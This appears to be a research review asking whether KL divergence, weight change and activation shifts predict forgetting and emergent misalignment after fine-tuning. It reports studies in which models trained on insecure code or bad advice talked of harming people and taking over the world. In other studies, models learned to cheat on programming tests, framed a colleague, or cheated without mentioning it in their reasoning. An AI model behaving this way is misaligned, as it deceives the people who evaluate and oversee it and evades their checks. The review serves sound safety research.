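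How well KL predicts lost capabilities also depends on whether it is measured per token or summed over the response. Across their 27 adapters, Davion and Rui found that the change in earlier abilities had a rank correlation of −0.188 with per-token KL and −0.480 with per-response KL. A larger KL went with a larger drop on both measures, but the relation was weak for per-token KL. No adapter's average changed by more than 3 points, so there was little forgetting to predict.

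### Distance on the new task or on the old ones

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far. They trained five pretrained Qwen models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) on mathematics, using SFT, RLVR and several kinds of distillation. They then measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the base on mathematics and on the seven other benchmarks used to measure forgetting. In every model, divergence on those seven benchmarks correlated positively with forgetting, and it did so more consistently than divergence on mathematics.

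The results for Qwen2.5-7B show how the two can come apart. The divergences are in hundredths of a nat.

| Training | Divergence on mathematics | Divergence on other tasks | Change in accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.70 | 2.63 | −4.50 points |
| RLVR | 4.06 | 0.34 | +0.23 |
| Distillation from its own SFT version | 7.08 | 1.94 | −2.72 |
| Distillation from its own RLVR version | 4.22 | 0.47 | −0.24 |
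| Distillation from a larger pretrained model | 0.61 | 1.00 | −2.70 |

Distillation from the larger model changed predictions on mathematics far less than RLVR did, but it caused much more forgetting. Distance measured only on the training task would therefore have been a misleading predictor of forgetting. The teacher differed from the student in many ways unrelated to mathematics, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the student picked up some of the teacher's general behavior. This distillation trained on the student's own responses, so on-policy data doesn't always prevent forgetting.

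Theory also supports measuring KL on the old tasks. The bound on average scores in *TMS* applies only to the prompts used to measure the KL. No comparable result connects KL on mathematics problems to scores on history questions.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested whether limiting KL reduces forgetting. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and penalized its KL from the original model on text resembling its pretraining data. The original model generated this text from only the marker that opens a document. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge benchmarks. In their smallest models, it worked less well after very long pretraining, apparently because the network had little spare capacity and had to overwrite old information to store new information.

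One small study, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, is hard to reconcile with either version of the KL explanation. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and measured KL on the benchmarks for earlier abilities. Their RL model had a larger KL than their SFT model but kept more of those abilities. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the base model relied on for the task, compared with 52% for the SFT model. But the RL run started from the SFT model, so the study doesn't compare RL and SFT from the same base. Two trained models are also too few to show that the share of these heads a model keeps predicts forgetting.

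Nobody can list everything a language model could do before training, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure of forgetting that didn't need old tasks. KL on the new task is easy to compute, and some researchers already use it as a substitute for measuring forgetting, as *GFT* (2026) does when comparing training methods. The distillation results make this substitution risky. None of these tests of KL used a language model with more than 8 billion parameters, so it is also uncertain how well either version works for the largest models.

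### From capabilities to dispositions

Even a perfect predictor of forgetting might not predict changes in dispositions. Forgetting is a drop in benchmark scores, and a model can develop a tendency to deceive without its scores dropping. For example, a model that has started to lie about whether its code passed the tests can still answer every general-knowledge question it answered before.

The benchmarks in these studies measure little about dispositions. Shenfeld and colleagues used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but only as one of six benchmarks in an average, so a 12-point drop on it would lower the average by 2 points. A model can also answer TruthfulQA's questions correctly and still deceive users about something else. Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring dispositions by including two sets of safety prompts among the five tasks in their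 average, but they too compared KL only with the average.

The best KL direction may also differ when looking for new misbehavior. If cheating rises from one response in 1,000 to one in two, the forward KL between those rates is only 0.69 nats, while the reverse KL is 2.76. Forward KL's small lead in the digit experiment is therefore a poor reason to prefer it for this purpose.

The theorem about RL doesn't rule out new misbehavior either, because success in the theorem means earning the reward. In the three-answer example, suppose C passes the automatic check by cheating. Rejection sampling then raises the rate of cheating from 10% to 25%, and the resulting policy is still the closest to the base model of all the policies that always earn the reward.

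One result on forgetting may apply more directly to dispositions. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly damaged skills that the models gained in post-training. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned the synthetic news, its mathematics score fell from 49.9% to 24.5%, while its score on a set of varied reasoning tasks, which post-training had barely improved, fell by only 1.4 points. Across benchmarks, the gain from post-training and the later loss had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. If refusing harmful requests behaves like these skills, further training could weaken it while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact. The model would then have moved away from the assistant that passed its safety tests, back toward its pretrained base.

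## Which measures track misalignment after narrow training

Emergent misalignment is a more direct test of distance measures than forgetting is, because a small amount of training on one subject changes a broad disposition. Most of the evidence comes from SFT, so it can show which measures respond to such a change but is a weaker guide to what RL does.

### Broad misbehavior from narrow data

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the model then talked about harming people and taking over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Later studies found the same effect after training on bad medical,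 legal and financial advice.

Schreiber and Goldstein asked two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down and shooting them.

In most of these studies, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which keeps gibberish out of the count.

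A measure that tracks this change should rise as a model becomes more misaligned, and it should rise less after harmless training of the same size, since any training moves a model. Domingues and colleagues trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. Of these, only Ministral-3-14B had an average shift above 0.090, reaching 0.275 after training on secure code. Other harmless data can have a larger effect. *Position* (2026) reports that after training on data it treats as benign, including a set of scatological preferences, 4.5% to 5.9% of models' coherent answers were misaligned, about the same rate other researchers had found after training on insecure code. A low rate of misaligned answers is therefore poor evidence that harmful content caused them.

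Calling two training runs "the same size" usually means they used the same number of examples and training steps, but they can still end at different distances from the base model.

### Smaller in weights, larger in KL

A model trained to give bad medical advice can learn to give bad advice about everything or only about medicine. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares these broad and narrow solutions. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a chat model gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions and bad advice on about 60% of medical ones.

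Training a model to give bad medical advice without making it broadly misaligned was surprisingly hard. A model trained on bad medical advice mixed with good advice on other subjects still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. Cutting the bad advice to one in twelve examples removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. With a KL penalty that kept it close to the original chat model on advice about other subjects, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

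The team trained each solution as a steering vector added to one layer's activations, as a rank-1 LoRA adapter and as a rank-32 adapter. A steering vector or a rank-1 adapter was enough for either solution, so the rank of an update can't distinguish them.

The size of the update does distinguish the broad solution from the narrow one, but it would rank the broadly misaligned model as closer to the chat model. When the researchers rescaled each update and measured the loss on the training data, the broad solution reached a lower loss, usually at a smaller norm. Yet its KL from the chat model was about twice that of the narrow solution, on both general and medical questions, so a ranking by KL would put it farther away.

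The KL result on general questions follows from the experiment's design, because the penalty kept the narrow model close to the chat model on those questions. The result on medical questions is more informative because the penalty did not apply to them. The rankings by KL and by update length can both be correct, because KL ≈ ½fd², where d is the length of the update and f is how sensitive the outputs are in its direction. If the broad update is 80% as long as the narrow one and has twice the KL, its f must be about three times as large.

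In this comparison, KL rises with misalignment and weight size does not. But the evidence comes from three pairs of models trained on one subject. It also doesn't show whether KL can distinguish harmful from harmless training, because both models in each pair learned to give harmful advice.

Some models trained with a weaker KL penalty seemed to have no general misalignment, but it appeared when the researchers scaled up the trained update. These models had learned the direction for broad misalignment, and the penalty had kept it too weak to show. Models trained with a stronger penalty stayed narrowly misaligned when their updates were scaled up, but they too became broadly misaligned when training continued without the penalty. Cohen and colleagues' theorem already gave a reason not to treat a small KL as proof of safety, and these results show that a small KL and a clean evaluation together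 aren't proof either. As an extra check, anyone with access to the weights can scale up the update and repeat the evaluation, which takes little compute.

### What penalties on distance prevent

If a distance tracks misalignment, limiting that distance during training should reduce misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two penalties. One limited the KL divergence from the original model on the training text. The other, LDIFS, limited the squared distance between the original and trained models' activations at every fifth layer.

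The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT on four harmful datasets. "Narrow" means questions like those in the training data.

| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | General, activation penalty | Narrow, no penalty | Narrow, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 26.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
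| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by more than 90% on every dataset, but it also suppressed the narrow behavior by 31% to 62%. The penalty that Soligo and colleagues used left the narrow behavior intact because it applied only to text on other subjects. The effect of a KL penalty therefore depends heavily on which text it is applied to.

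The KL penalty also blocked some harmless learning. In one task, the model had to simplify algebra in which the operators had swapped meanings. Ordinary SFT reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three harder levels, while SFT with the KL penalty reached 0% to 1%. The penalty did less harm or none on other tasks. With the penalty, accuracy on questions in Faroese rose from 41.6% to 44.6%, and accuracy fell from 90.7% to 87.7% in a small GRPO test on grade-school mathematics.

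Learning the swapped operators evidently requires a large KL on those problems, even though the task is harmless. A large KL alone therefore doesn't distinguish broad misalignment from learning an unusual kind of algebra.

The activation penalty had almost no effect on misalignment. It didn't affect learning of the swapped operators either, so the simplest explanation is that it was too weak to restrain the model much. Activation distance might instead be irrelevant to misalignment. Measuring how far the activations moved with and without the penalty would show which explanation is right.

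In the most successful defense overall, Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models gave their answers a much lower probability than the original model did. General misalignment fell by about 94% on average without any direct limit on distance from the base, and the model still learned the narrow behavior and, in separate runs, the swapped operators. Most of these scores come from single runs, but the gap between methods is large. Preventing broad misalignment doesn't seem to require keeping the model close to its base on everything it learns.

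### Training past the task

To study when misalignment appears during training, Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a version trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the open models did with both random seeds. Those two models had more than 200 billion parameters each, and across all the models, size correlated with the effect (r = 0.67).

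Smaller models can also become misaligned. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table above gave misaligned answers to a quarter of general questions after training on bad legal advice. Insecure code seems to trigger little misalignment in smaller models, so a study that used only insecure code would make them look safer than they are.

In the open models that became misaligned, misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. The researchers had no access to checkpoints for GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the original value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

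Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a related pattern in SFT runs on other harmful datasets. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not make models much less misaligned when they learned the data equally well.

KL and weight change usually grow over a training run, so within a single harmful run almost any distance measure will correlate with misalignment, and so will the step count. Comparing against the secure-code runs is a better test because they had the same number of steps but much less misalignment. To be useful, a measure would have to differ between the secure and insecure versions at the same step.

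Early stopping may also hide misalignment rather than prevent it. Schreiber and Goldstein count a checkpoint as safe if it shows no statistically significant difference from the secure version, so a safe checkpoint could still be slightly misaligned. When they used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, while the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 deteriorated only about as much as its secure-code control. The Qwen result resembles the one with a weak KL penalty, where the model had already learned something that an ordinary evaluation didn't detect.

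### The likelihood of fixed answers

Researchers can write a set of misaligned answers and measure how much training raises their probability, instead of sampling new answers. This takes little compute and needs no judge once the answers are written. It also gives a continuous number, even when a judge might find no misaligned answers among the samples.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, shows how badly it can mislead. He trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad data from four domains, and separately on harmless data with the same number of tokens, also from four domains. The table gives the average rise in the log probability of fixed misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

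| Training data | Rise in log probability | Misaligned answers when generating freely |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 128.2 nats | 26.9% |
| Harmless | 115.2 nats | 1.0% |

Harmless training raised the likelihood of misaligned answers 90% as much as bad training did, but produced almost none of the misbehavior. Aligned answers to the same questions also became more probable. Comparing the two sets of answers cancels changes that affect both, but still leaves a large shift after harmless training. Nadaf's figures imply that the gap moved toward the misaligned answers by about 44 nats after bad training and 38 after harmless training.

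One possible reason is that a particular answer can become far more probable and still never appear. If an answer starts with a probability of e<sup>−300</sup> and gains 115 nats, its probability is still only e<sup>−185</sup>. Much of the gain could come from length, tone or phrasing that the fixed answers share with the training data. Nadaf did not identify why the aligned answers became more probable.

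Even the direction of the first training step tracked misalignment poorly. A step on ordinary chat pointed toward the misaligned answers slightly more than a step on insecure code did. When Nadaf compared identical code presented as insecure or as educational, the insecure version pointed toward those answers only about 7% more strongly.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, got more encouraging results from a score averaged over tokens. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on a different kind of bad advice. On ten pairs of answers held out from the main analysis, each model's preference had moved toward the misaligned answer by about 0.29 nats per token. The models also gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated questions. The score therefore rose with misalignment, but it was nearly the same for all three models, even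 though the one trained on bad financial advice gave misaligned answers more often.

Their control, trained on good medical advice, still preferred the aligned answers and produced no misaligned ones in 112 attempts, but those attempts used different prompts, so the comparison is not matched. Nadaf's larger control is more relevant, and it gives good reason not to use likelihood shifts on fixed answers in place of generated behavior.

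### Shifts in activations

The direction of an activation shift is more informative than its size. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) measured how fine-tuning changed the activations at the end of each training prompt, and averaged the changes into one vector per layer. Adding these vectors to the base model's activations on unrelated questions produced significantly more misaligned answers than adding a random vector. CKA would not detect a constant shift like this.

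Before any harmful training, Nadaf had the original model process identical responses with a system prompt describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and used the differences in activations to define a small set of directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout the harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model's activations raised misaligned answers from zero to as much as 45.4%.

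The same experiment shows why the total size of an update is uninformative. The component of the weight change associated with the persona made up only 0.3% of the total, and subtracting it afterwards did not reduce misalignment. The part of the change that mattered for misalignment wasn't easy to isolate.

These results call for caution, partly because they all come from one 14-billion-parameter model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked more than general misalignment. In addition, a random vector is a weak control. A stronger one would be the shift that training on good advice causes along the same directions.

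Researchers disagree about whether there is one misalignment direction to measure. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets converged on the same direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this holds mainly for datasets with a similar format. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the cosine similarity between directions averaged 0.77 for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. A monitor built on one direction could therefore miss misalignment caused by training on another kind of data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures, and traced some apparent recoveries from misalignment to differences in response length.

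Li and colleagues also used activations to predict, before any harmful training, which prompts would be affected. They measured the distance between the base model's activations on each test prompt and its average activations on the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated it after averaging prompts in groups of up to 20, which reduces noise, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

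This measure is a distance between prompts, not between models. Because it depends only on the training prompts, two datasets with the same questions would get the same score even if one gave good advice and the other bad. Evaluators can use it to choose where to look for misalignment, but not to determine whether training has caused any.

### Models trained on their own responses

RL can cause emergent misalignment too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reasoning models rewarded for incorrect answers on narrow subjects became broadly misaligned. The effect was stronger in models without safety training. The paper suggests that general misalignment must be "easy to specify", since a reward carries so little information.

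On-policy training may not offer much protection either. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used a misaligned teacher model to train aligned students on harmless prompts. In one method, the student wrote every response and the teacher only scored its tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the misalignment rate from 6.7% to 67.2%, compared with 57.6% for SFT on the teacher's responses. In a test with Qwen3-14B, discarding the student's misaligned responses before each update didn't help.

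This teacher was already misaligned, and its score for every token carries far more information than a pass-or-fail reward, so ordinary RLVR may be much safer. Dubiński and colleagues found that on-policy training reduced the misalignment that one trigger caused in GPT-4.1 from about 21.8% to 11.7%.

The closest RL test of distance is *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained Olmo and GPT-OSS models on programming problems whose tests could be cheated. The system prompt described the possible cheats and told the models not to use them. The researchers logged KL during training, but they compared misalignment across values of the KL penalty coefficient rather than across measured distances.

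Most of the models learned to cheat, but they did not consistently become broadly misaligned. Olmo-7B averaged 4.0% across the misalignment evaluations without a KL penalty and 4.3% with a coefficient of 0.02. In a test where it could frame a colleague, it did so 18% of the time in both cases. By contrast, Olmo-32B learned the cheats faster and showed some misalignment with lower coefficients.

Random variation makes such differences hard to interpret. In another set-up, where Olmo-7B learned about the cheats from synthetic documents before RL, the model framed a colleague 65% of the time with one seed and 39% with the other. The control for this model, given the same RL with the cheats disabled, also drifted slightly toward misalignment.

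The KL penalty, which holds a model closer to its base, may also make the model's misbehavior harder to notice. Of two Olmo-7B runs with similar rates of cheating, the one with the penalty more often cheated without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Golechha and colleagues caution that they have not repeated this with enough seeds to be sure the penalty was responsible.

Golechha and colleagues have released their trained models, so other researchers could measure their KL, weight change and activation shifts and compare these with the published misalignment rates. Repeating the measurements on models trained with the cheats disabled would show whether any of these distances tracks misalignment rather than RL in general.
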